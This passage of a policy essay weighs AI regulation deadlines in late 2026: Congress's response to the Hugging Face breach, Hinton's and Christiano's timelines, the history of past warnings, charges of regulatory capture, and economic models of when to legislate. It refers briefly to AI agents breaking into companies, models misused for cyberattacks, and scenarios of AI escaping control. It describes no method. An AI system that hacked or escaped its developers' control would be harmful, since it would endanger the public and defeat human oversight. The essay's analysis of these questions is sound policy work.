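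Hayes also argues that journalists find it hard to build a story around consensus. Supporters of AI rules therefore face an awkward choice between a bill that both parties like, which is easier to pass but may get little coverage, and a fight with the president, which would keep AI in the news but make a law harder to pass.

### An opening that comes too late

If legislators act only after visible harm, the timing of an accident can matter more than the timing of any warning. Fear would speed up the vote in Congress far more than the preparations that follow it, as it did with the emergency laws of 2008 and 2020.

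Most of the SAFE AI Act's duties would take effect 18 months after enactment. Suppose Congress would normally take a year to pass it, but only a month after an accident. Those duties would then apply 30 months from now if Congress started today, or 19 months after the accident if it waited for one. Waiting would therefore put the rules in place sooner only if the accident happened within 11 months.

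The same 19 months give the last date on which an accident could still lead to a rule in time:

| Closing event | Last useful date for the accident |
|---|---|
| May 2028, the end of the 18 months that Hinton relayed | October 2026, already past |
| November 2029, the end of Christiano's three years | April 2028 |

These dates assume that the accident leaves people in control.

Hinton expects a disaster to change minds. He told The Guardian, "Either later this year or next year we’ll see Chernobyl", and added that this "may be enough to make people really pay attention" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*). He was thinking of an attack on power generation that causes a massive brownout, or one that takes down the financial system, and he believes the world could recover.

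News outlets have mixed up Hinton's nuclear comparisons. TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off never developing it* links Three Mile Island, the partial meltdown at a Pennsylvania power station in 1979, to a serious AI incident still to come. But in a later interview with Channel 4 News, Hinton compared the Hugging Face breach to Three Mile Island, as a warning of something worse, according to Dir.bg's *"Кръстникът на AI": Все още сме нямали AI-Чернобил. Но той ще дойде*. In his view, then, AI's Three Mile Island has already happened without making governments act, and it may take a Chernobyl to make them do so.

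The AI "Chernobyl" he predicts could come as late as December 2027, after the year he gave Congress ends around September. Even an accident in January 2027 would leave only eight months, less than half of the SAFE AI Act's preparation time. Siobhan Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, also reports that he thinks recursive self-improvement is close. He expects a disaster to impress "world leaders other than Trump", but an American law would normally need Trump's signature.

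### Whether disasters produce good laws

After Three Mile Island, the nuclear companies acted faster than Congress. Before the end of 1979, they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which experts from each company inspect the others' plants. The Los Angeles Times article *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) credits the institute with making the industry safer and more profitable, though its author sits on the institute's advisory board. He concedes that industries regulate themselves partly because they fear stricter government regulation, and that the US government may no longer be able to make that threat credible for AI.

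When the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could already order changes to reactors and delay new licences without a new law. No federal agency has similar powers over AI developers, so Congress would have to create more of the regulatory system after a comparable AI accident.

After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments took five months to adopt a convention on notifying one another of nuclear accidents. A convention on the safety of the reactors themselves was harder to agree on and came into force only in 1996, so fear evidently did much less to speed it up.

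Hinton's other comparison is a better argument for legislating after a disaster. In the Tom's Guide article *We would have been better off never developing it*, he says technology companies want governments to treat AI as they treated thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, by letting companies release it and suing them afterwards. Thalidomide also led to a lasting American law. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, but his bill was in trouble when newspapers reported in July 1962 how narrowly the United States had escaped the drug. By October, companies had to prove that a new drug worked before they could sell it. Most of the victims lived in other countries, so an AI disaster abroad might also be enough to move Congress.

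In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that that law had sharply reduced the number of new drugs without making them better on average, though economists have disputed his estimates since. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, is cited more often as an example of hurried law. The legal scholar Roberta Romano argued in 2005 that Congress had adopted ideas that policy entrepreneurs had long promoted, even though most research suggested they wouldn't work. A 2014 review by John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan found signs that financial reporting had improved, but could not establish whether the benefits exceeded the costs.

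In these cases, the disaster mostly determined when Congress acted, while much of the content of the laws came from existing drafts and ideas. A law passed quickly can therefore still be good, but frightened legislators are poor judges of which draft to choose. If criminals used an openly available model to cause a blackout, Congress might pass strict security rules for power companies without regulating research inside AI laboratories.

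### The Hugging Face breach and the autumn in Congress

The July breach only partly fits Birkland's description of a focusing event. It was sudden and unusual, and it showed that worse could happen. But it mainly damaged one company, nobody died, and the public saw nothing until the companies explained what their systems had done.

Members of the House introduced the Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but the disclosure had less effect than the timing suggests. The FRONTIER Act came from the June draft, and two days is hardly enough time to write a bill from scratch. The breach gave lawmakers a problem to which they could attach existing proposals, much as Kingdon would expect.

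Attention peaked only in September, after Coxon's resignation and the company heads' calls for a slowdown. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributes the sudden concern in Congress to these warnings from the industry. The breach mattered because the people giving the warnings could cite it as a real incident.

Lawmakers could not turn this attention into an agreed bill. On 12 September, VandeHei (2026) wrote in *It's not too late* that there was a broad understanding, at least in private, of what could be done quickly. Three days later, Roll Call found that neither party had united behind a plan and that no bill had a critical mass of support. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was working with Klobuchar on a bill but didn't know whether it would "get any traction". Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee,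 opposed a light-touch law and any weak federal standard that would override state rules. Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch.

Some leaders also denied that there was a problem for Congress to solve. Trump called the warnings a "hoax", and Mike Johnson, the Republican House speaker, said they were overstated and that companies could regulate themselves. Senator Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to work out its own rules first, some of which Congress could then write into law.

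AI legislation lost its remaining chance of passing because Congress had too little time left on its calendar. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, thought no AI measure was far enough along to get a vote, and Senator Kennedy told Everett and Gold that his own kill switch bill seemed the only doable one in the near term.

The White House accord at the end of the month may have relieved some of the pressure. A voluntary promise lets people feel they have dealt with an issue, and Kingdon listed that feeling among the reasons openings close. Democrats evidently did not feel that way, since they kept writing bills through the autumn.

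### The November elections

On 3 November, Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for Republicans, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidates, Lau and colleagues report. Voters also approved 37 measures to restrict data centres and only one to allow their expansion, according to Tom's Guide. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans had said AI was developing "too fast".

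These numbers show that the public wants something done, but not which law it wants. The exit poll put AI and data centres in one question, so a voter angry about electricity bills and one who fears superintelligence could give the same answer. The 64% who agreed that AI was moving too fast did not have to weigh slowing it down against slower medical research or a fall in the stock market. Downs would expect some of them to change their minds once they saw the downsides.

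In early December, a group called Irreplaceable started a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, according to WPXI. The earlier movement shows how far public support can get when the president is opposed. In 1982, voters in most of the states that held referendums on a freeze approved it. The House passed a non-binding resolution the next year, but the Senate rejected it, President Reagan remained opposed, and the superpowers kept building weapons.

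Trump will have similar power in January. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. Overriding a veto would take two thirds of each house, including 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. Congress overrode him once in his first term, on the annual defence bill in January 2021. Adding AI rules to a bill like that may be a better plan than hoping he will sign them separately.

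Some members of Congress are already trying this with chip exports. In November, a scandal involving the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia drew attention to chip sales to China, and members already had several draft bills on the subject. Within weeks, Lau and colleagues report, they began trying to add parts of these to the defence bill, and the leaders of both parties in the House supported the idea. They responded quickly because the drafts existed and because limiting China's access to chips appeals to both parties. A testing law for American companies has less bipartisan appeal.

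Democrats could also look for terms that Trump would accept. Owen Daniels, an analyst at Georgetown University, suggests in WPXI's report that they align their bills with the White House's March legislative framework, whose goals include protecting children, holding down electricity prices and respecting intellectual property. None of these goals would require a developer to test a frontier model for loss of control. A law built around them could pass and still use up the political opportunity to require such tests, because many voters would think Congress had dealt with AI.

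### Which conditions hold in December

| Condition | Mid-September 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A recognised problem | Partly. Many members were alarmed, but Trump and Johnson dismissed the danger | Yes among voters and most Democrats; Republicans are divided |
| A worked-out proposal | Hardly. Several bills, none with broad support | Partly. More detailed texts, but no agreement on the main ideas |
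| Favourable politics | No. A hostile president and almost no session days | Not yet. A favourable Congress from January, but the same president |

The new Congress is the clearest change since September. More than two dozen House members from both parties have helped keep the problem in view by joining an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate incidents quickly and tell Congress how to respond. In September, members had to rely on companies, the press and private briefings to learn what had gone wrong.

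The proposals have improved more than legislators' agreement on them has. Legislators have their own bills and a draft from Anthropic, which draws on ideas that the company says it has promoted to them since June, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. They could start from any of these texts, but WPXI reports that they still lack consensus on the core ideas and on whether a federal law should displace state rules.

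They also haven't decided who should handle AI legislation. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their authority. Without such a panel, a broad bill could have to go through as many as eight committees, as the June draft would have.

Trump remains the largest obstacle to legislation, and a disaster might not change his mind. Nat Purser, who lobbies for mandatory audits of frontier developers, nevertheless sees "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress", because the public has become more engaged and states keep passing their own laws. A deal is plausible on incident reporting or audits, which several bills share and some of the companies already accept. A power to block or slow frontier development would probably require either a change in the president's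 position or an event that frightened many Republicans.

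## Earlier deadlines and the credibility of those who set them

When the new Congress meets in January 2027, its members will hear that little time remains to regulate AI, and some will remember hearing it before. One way to judge such warnings is to compare what was supposed to happen by earlier deadlines, now passed, with what did happen. It also helps to ask whether anything on those dates would have made later action fail.

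### Anthropic's eighteen months

On 31 October 2024, a month after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act "in the next eighteen months", arguing that the chance to prevent harm was quickly disappearing.

Anthropic's main evidence was a year of rising test scores. On SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, the best score it cited rose from 1.96% in October 2023 to 49% in October 2024. On the hardest part of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, scores rose from 38.8% to 77.3% in ten months, while human experts scored 81.2%. Anthropic also recalled its warning, made about a year earlier, that frontier models might pose real risks in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons within two to three years. It now believed those risks were "substantially closer", though it conceded that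 AI still gave a would-be weapon maker only slightly more help than existing software and the internet.

The company wanted simple laws that would make developers publish their safety policies and test results and would give them reasons to make those policies effective. It preferred a federal law but doubted Congress would act fast enough, so it proposed state laws as a backstop.

Anthropic did not explain how it arrived at eighteen months. The earlier warning pointed to a date between about October 2025 and October 2026, and the deadline of the end of April 2026 falls in the middle of that range. If Anthropic chose the deadline that way, it did not allow for the time a law takes to come into force, so a government that passed one on the last day would have bound developers only after the risks were expected.

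By the end of April 2026, state legislation, Anthropic's backstop, had achieved more than federal legislation, its first choice. California's SB 53 had been in force for four months and required much of the disclosure that Anthropic had asked for. New York had passed a similar law, but developers did not yet have to comply with it. The EU's duties for general-purpose models had taken effect in August 2025, although the EU had adopted them before Anthropic's post. Congress had passed no comparable law, and President Trump had weakened federal rules by revoking the 2023 reporting requirement.

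The forecast of cyber risks was accurate. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude models to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about thirty targets, that AI had done most of the work, and that a few of the break-ins had succeeded. Some security researchers complained that the company had published too little technical detail for others to check this. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is better evidence, because outside investigators examined it. It came ten weeks after the eighteen months ended, but within the two to three years given in the earlier warning.

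There is less evidence for the forecast about weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. This precaution does not show that the model could do so.

Governments therefore missed the chance to have tested rules in place before AI agents began breaking into companies, but they could still act in other ways. The US government forced Anthropic to suspend two models in June, and Illinois passed its audit law at about the same time. Amodei later said a detailed law written in 2024 might have missed the real danger, so missing the deadline probably did less harm than the post implied.

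### Radiologists, governors and a six-month pause

Hinton set his best-known deadline at a conference in Toronto in 2016. He said that people should stop training radiologists, and that it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. According to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the number of active radiologists in the United States has instead grown by about 10%, and hospitals can't find enough of them. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025.

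Hinton had treated one task as the whole job. Radiologists also advise other doctors and monitor patients, and some perform procedures. The US public health insurance programmes pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading. AI tools have also increased demand for scans by helping to make them cheaper and faster. Hinton admitted in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He maintained that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

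The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice, which could have done more harm. A radiology residency lasts five or six years, so if hospitals had stopped training radiologists in 2016, they would have needed most of a decade to repair the damage. Gans also recalls that two other leading AI researchers, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, were on stage and neither objected, but agreement among AI researchers was poor evidence about what hospitals would do.

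Elon Musk's appeal to US governors in July 2017 is harder to score because he gave no date. *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’* (Morris, 2017) quotes him as saying that "by the time we are reactive with AI regulation, it’s too late". Musk wanted regulators to make every company pause and check that its AI was safe, since shareholders would punish any company that paused alone. He did not say what would make it too late, so the governors could have acted the next week or ten years later and still claimed to have followed his advice. California's SB 53 took effect eight and a half years after he spoke.

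Musk had been more precise in 2014, when he put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or ten at most, in an online comment that he soon deleted. Those ten years ended in 2024 without anything like the threat to civilisation that he described to the governors.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Musk and Bengio. No major laboratory announced such a pause, no government imposed one, and within a year Anthropic and Google had released models that rivalled GPT-4.

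The letter asked for a pause of at least six months, during which developers were to agree on safety protocols. It did not predict a disaster by September 2023, although people sometimes cite it as a failed prediction of one. The request failed, but the absence of a disaster in those six months does not show whether the signatories were right about the danger.

In early 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing up to 90% of software code within six to nine months. Kahn (2026) judges in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* that this largely came true at Anthropic, while AI wrote about 20% to 40% of the code at most other businesses.

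| Warning | What was to happen | By when | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016 | AI does better than radiologists | 2021, or 2026 at the latest | More radiologists, and a shortage |
| Musk, 2017 | Governments regulate AI before it is too late | No date | First binding rules in a US state in 2026 |
| Open letter, 2023 | Laboratories pause for six months | Immediately | No pause |
| Anthropic, about October 2023 | Real cyber and weapons risks | October 2025 to October 2026 | Cyberattacks using AI; weapons risk unclear |
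| Anthropic, October 2024 | Governments adopt targeted rules | April 2026 | State laws, but no federal law |
| Amodei, early 2025 | AI writes up to 90% of code | End of 2025 | Largely true at Anthropic, not elsewhere |

### What a passed deadline shows

Of these warnings, only Hinton's and Amodei's contain a forecast that plainly failed, and Amodei's did so only outside his own company. Both men greatly overestimated how quickly other people would change the way they worked. Kahn finds Amodei largely accurate about when AI would gain certain abilities and less so about its effects. If that pattern holds, legislators should be more sceptical of dated forecasts about jobs than of those about hacking or AI research, since a system could escape its developer's control without first being adopted by organisations such as hospitals. The pattern rests on a few cases, though, and by his own account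 Hinton has also erred in the other direction. In 2023, he said he had once thought that AI smarter than people was thirty to fifty years away or more, but no longer did.

A deadline can also pass because the chance to act in time really is gone. In June 2017, a group of prominent climate scientists and policymakers warned in a *Nature* essay, "Three years to safeguard our climate", that if emissions kept rising after 2020, or even stayed level, the temperature goals of the Paris Agreement would become "almost unattainable". Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) returned to the essay when the three years were up and asked, "Now what?" Emissions fell in 2020 because of the pandemic, then rose to new records, and 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than before industrialisation. The essay was close to right about the stricter Paris goal of 1.5°C,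 but governments could still limit warming to 2°C, and every reduction in emissions still helps.

Sometimes a deadline passes without disaster because people met it. Programmers spent years fixing computers that stored the year as two digits, and when 1 January 2000 brought only minor failures, many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary. Nobody could defend the deadline Anthropic set in 2024 by arguing that governments acted in time, because the laws in force by April 2026 were too new and too modest to have prevented much.

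Even when a forecast was about a disaster and none occurred, the amount of trust the forecaster should lose depends on the odds he gave. Take someone who at first thinks it equally likely that a warner is right, with a yearly risk of disaster of q, and that a sceptic is right, with no risk at all. After n years without a disaster, the chance that the warner was right is:

(1 − q)ⁿ ÷ [(1 − q)ⁿ + 1]

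If the warner had put the risk at 90% a year, one quiet year would cut the chance that he was right from 50% to 9%. If he had put it at 10%, one quiet year would cut that chance only to 47%, and five quiet years to 37%. Christiano's estimate for the year to November 2027 is closer to 10% than to 90%, so his reputation should hardly suffer if nothing happens. Hinton gave no odds when he said "maybe a year", so his credibility is more at risk.

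If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it, so any list of past extinction forecasts contains only failures. Smaller events that people survive, such as the attack on Hugging Face, are better evidence about whether the danger is growing.

### The objection to setting deadlines at all

Climate researchers have argued about whether deadlines do more harm than good, even when the problem is serious. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces how the "12 years" deadline became prominent. The UN climate panel had estimated that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052, or 12 to 34 years from 2018. Campaigners and headline writers kept only the lower number. Hinton also kept only one number when he repeated Christiano's "six to 18 months", but he kept the higher one.

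Asayama and colleagues expect several kinds of damage:

- When the date passes without a visible disaster, people may stop believing the scientists, as the villagers stopped believing the boy who cried wolf.
- Countdown clocks suggest a cliff edge after which nothing can help, which may leave people resigned to their fate.
- Politicians under time pressure may find ways to extend the deadline without solving the problem, such as redefining the target or relying on a stopgap.
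- A government may use talk of an emergency to justify authoritarian measures.
- Success comes to mean meeting the date, and people neglect whether a policy is fair or will last.
- The alarm mostly reaches people who are already worried and alienates others whose support a lasting law would need.

Several of these risks already apply to AI. Guterres's request at the Barbados summit in effect extended the Red Lines deadline by almost a year. Companies can meet the White House accord's first date by hiring an auditor, even if the audit has not started. If Congress has passed no law by September 2027 and people are still in control of AI, opponents of regulation will quote Hinton's "maybe a year" for a long time.

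There is some evidence of fatalism about the climate. In a 2021 survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, more than half agreed that humanity is doomed. The survey did not test whether deadlines contributed to this belief, which floods, fires and slow government action could also explain.

Evidence is mixed on whether false alarms make people trust warnings less. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with more false alarms. But the geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found little such effect when they studied two hurricanes that threatened the Carolinas within weeks of each other in 1996. A false alarm for the first hurricane had little effect on whether people left before the second. Tornado and hurricane warnings come often enough for people to learn how reliable they are,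 unlike warnings of an AI takeover.

Defenders of deadlines can point to results. Asayama and colleagues themselves credit the 2030 date with helping to inspire school strikes and the British parliament's declaration of a climate emergency. In June 2019, eight months after the UN panel's report, Britain made net-zero emissions by 2050 a legal duty. Wagner and Samaras's argument about slow infrastructure also supports deadlines, because it justifies a date for starting even if no disaster happens then. A legislature has to choose among many urgent subjects, and it can easily postpone acting on a warning without a date, such as Musk's in 2017.

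The cliff-edge objection is weaker against warnings about loss of control than it was in climate policy. Asayama and colleagues call the edge an illusion because climate damage is likely to come slowly and intermittently. That description also fits cyberattacks, but not an AI takeover. A sensible response is to publish each deadline with the range of possible dates, the event it refers to and the odds of that event.

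### Fear as a business strategy

Critics also question the motives behind the warnings. In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, for example by obtaining rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also quotes Sacks as blaming the company for a "state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei published a long rebuttal. The investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys",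 though Fortune (2025) notes that his firm has invested in it.

Sacks repeated the charge on 13 September 2026, after Amodei and Altman called for slower development. He told them to "go ahead" and slow down by themselves. If they instead demanded their preferred rules first, he wrote, it would prove to be "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* also quotes his suspicion that the companies fear lawsuits if their products enable a truly damaging cyberattack. They may fear this, but the lawsuits would be a serious threat only if such an attack were a real possibility.

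Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has attacked Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of catastrophe. "That 10 percent chance is not grounded on science", he said in September, according to Scribner (2026) in *Enough predictions*, and he called the record of people who predict doom "literally horrible". Dina (2026) reports in *'Don't ship the product'* that Huang cited the forecast about radiologists. Huang also argues that such talk does harm, for instance by scaring young people away from college.

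Huang is right that nobody has calculated the 10%. Hinton himself told CNN in August that estimates like his own are a "wild guess". But Huang's figure has no better basis. He said there was "a 0% chance" that the world would end by 2030 (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). If the evidence is too thin to support 10%, it is also too thin to support 0%, which would require certainty.

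The critics have financial interests too. Nvidia sells chips to AI companies, which would buy fewer if they slowed down. Hinton made this point in reply, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* lists SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, among the companies Sacks has invested in. If a financial interest were enough to dismiss an argument, almost nobody who knows the industry well could take part in the debate.

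A warning can be both sincere and profitable. Kahn calls a 20,000-word essay that Amodei published in January 2026 partly a "marketing message", because the safety work it praises also makes Anthropic's models more reliable and so more attractive to businesses. He adds that this doesn't make Amodei insincere. The economist Bruce Yandle described a similar mixture of motives in 1983. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers profited because the bans closed their competitors, but those profits were not evidence for or against the Baptists' position.

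The warners' defenders make three points in reply. The first is that insiders see systems before the public does. Anthropic wrote in its 2024 post that AI companies could see continued progress in undisclosed systems. Seven weeks later, OpenAI announced o3, which scored 87.7% on GPQA questions on which experts had scored 81.2%. METR's 2026 study found that Anthropic's public report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In both cases, insiders knew something that outsiders did not. But inside knowledge of a model is little help in judging how quickly a legislature can act or what happens after control is lost.

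Some people who issued warnings also gave up money or a position to speak. Hinton left Google. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later let him keep the shares. Such sacrifices are good evidence that people believe what they say, but no evidence that the date is right. Amodei and Altman still run their companies, so this evidence of sincerity doesn't apply to them.

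Third, some companies ask for rules that would bind them. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue whose models used more than 10^26 operations in training. They cover Anthropic and almost no start-ups, so the law is a poor example of what Sacks complained about. A federal licence for frontier models would be a better example, because new competitors would face months of tests before they could earn anything, while established companies could pay for the tests out of current sales.

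Sacks advises slowing down alone, but Dina reports that more than 1,300 employees of AI laboratories signed a letter saying that competition puts each company under intense pressure not to. Huang denied that anyone forces a company to release an untested product, but he supported the letter's call for outside auditors. He also said that if laboratories could not contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down", which would be harsher than anything Amodei has proposed. Anthropic has since delayed training its latest model over safety concerns. By Sacks's own test, this is some evidence against the capture charge.

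### Whether the lobbying matched the warnings

A company's lobbying on specific bills is a better guide to its motives than its essays are. Anthropic's record mostly fits its warnings. In July 2024, it asked for changes to SB 1047 that would have weakened the state's power to penalise a developer before any harm had occurred. After legislators adopted some of them, it said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not formally endorse it. In June 2025, Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September, and in February 2026 it gave $20 million to a political group that supports AI safeguards.

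OpenAI's record fits much less well. In May 2023, Altman told the Senate that the government should license the most powerful models. The next month, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to weaken the AI Act. The company opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and asked the White House for relief from state laws in March 2025. Two months later, Altman told senators that requiring approval before a release would be "disastrous". In August 2025, Brockman helped fund a political group with more than $100 million to oppose strict state rules. Hong notes that before Altman joined Amodei's call for a slowdown, he had argued that regulation would hinder AI companies. He may have changed his mind because the models had changed, but legislators have good reason to wait and see which bills his company supports.

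Huang is partly right that the companies that want to slow down are "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have." Competitors who agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law, so they want an exemption, which a cartel would also want. Anthropic's draft federal bill would also stop most officials from suspending a model. But the draft would create a new way for a court to halt a model, and SB 53 added duties that no earlier law contained, so relief is not all the companies want.

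A company's public positions may not match what its lobbyists request in private. American companies have to report how much they spend on lobbying and which bills they discuss, but not whether they support those bills or what changes they want. A senator who suspects a company of warning about AI in public while trying to weaken a testing bill in private would have to ask colleagues what its lobbyists had told them.

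## Whether to legislate early or wait for evidence

Even a legislator who trusts the warnings may hesitate to pass a law now, because a law written next year could draw on another year of evidence. The British researcher David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow".

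His example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908, people could still have changed the design and use of cars easily, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the harm, but changing cars meant changing many other things that had come to depend on them. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, change also faces a political obstacle, because groups form around a technology and have an interest in keeping it.

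Collingridge did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem, so he advised people to make decisions they could correct. They should be able to discover a mistake "quickly and cheaply" and undo it at little expense, and they should keep several technical options open. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his argument. Applied to AI, his advice would favour a law with modest duties, an early review and an agency that can amend the details.

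Croy objects that the ability to correct mistakes costs money, and that someone who can't predict the harm can't tell how much to spend on it. Nobody in 1908 could have estimated what it would cost to monitor the air for exhaust fumes. He also thinks Collingridge exaggerated how ignorant people are at the start. The electric car of 1990 was new in some ways, but its effects were much easier to forecast than those of the first cars. This point is useful for AI because security specialists knew a lot about hacking before AI agents did any, whereas nobody has any experience of a system far cleverer than people. Legislators therefore have less to gain from waiting for evidence about hacking than about superintelligence, although an error about superintelligence could do far more harm.

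### What it is worth to decide later

Economists can put a value on waiting. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a government deciding whether to develop a natural area. If it preserves the area now, it can still develop it later, but it can't undo development. When officials expect to learn more about the consequences, preserving the area has an extra benefit because they can still act on what they learn. Arrow and Fisher called this benefit quasi-option value. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year and called the benefit option value.

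Henry (1974) showed in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* that planners who replace an uncertain future with a single average forecast will take irreversible steps too often. His example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explain in *Quasi-Option Value* that planners should count the lost option value against an irreversible step, but that a large enough benefit can still justify taking it. A legislature also gains no option value from a year's delay if it learns nothing about AI in that time.

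Both supporters and opponents of early AI laws can appeal to this argument, because they have different irreversible steps in mind. Supporters think of published model weights, which nobody can recall, and of a permanent loss of control. Opponents think of money that companies can't recover once they have spent it on pointless compliance, and of bad laws that a legislature may find hard to repeal. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too, for example when firms have to buy equipment that has only one use. *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Timing*, a study of pollution policy, treats irreversible damage as a reason to act sooner and irreversible spending on the policy as a reason to act later.

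Delaying a useful technology can also cause irreversible losses. If a testing rule delays a medical AI system by a year, approving it later won't help patients who died in the meantime. Rules can discourage invention too. The economist Joshua Gans cites a finding by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo that patents on medical implants fell by 35% when it seemed makers might become liable for more of the harm their products caused.

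The legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommends, in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, that regulators who know little about an irreversible harm should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. He warns that every choice can carry irreversible harms, so regulators have to compare their sizes. In the case of AI, delaying a useful medicine by a year could lead to many deaths, but a government can end the delay when it discovers the mistake, which it could not do after a permanent loss of control.

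### Two models with different advice

In two economic models of AI, whether a government should legislate early or wait depends largely on how it learns about the risk. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may lead to a disaster. If the disaster happens, some sectors can't switch back. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one lowers the chance that it will ever happen.

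In their numerical illustration, there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, and if it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to appear. By their formula, 20 years without a disaster would reduce the 20% to about 8%. They also assume that half of the sectors using the technology could not give it up after a disaster, and that the yearly damage would be one to five times what those sectors produce. Under these assumptions, the best plan takes about 40 years to introduce the technology everywhere if it grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

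In the model, a more capable technology should spread more slowly for two reasons. It does more damage when it goes wrong, and the faster growth it brings makes benefits in the distant future more important, so a delay at the beginning matters less. In the summary of the published version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) specify that this result holds when the damage is large. The figures of 40 and 60 years are not forecasts, and they admit there is a "huge amount of uncertainty" about the numbers they put in.

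In this model, companies would not follow this slow plan by themselves, because they bear only part of the damage. A government would have to legislate early to hold them back, imposing taxes or temporary bans before the technology had spread.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes one of Acemoglu and Lensman's assumptions and reaches different advice. They assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, however little they use the technology, which Gans calls "lab learning". He assumes instead that harm becomes visible only when people use AI, and that wider use makes it more likely to be noticed. Under this assumption, a government that can withdraw AI after discovering harm should encourage rapid adoption, even if it is somewhat pessimistic about the result.

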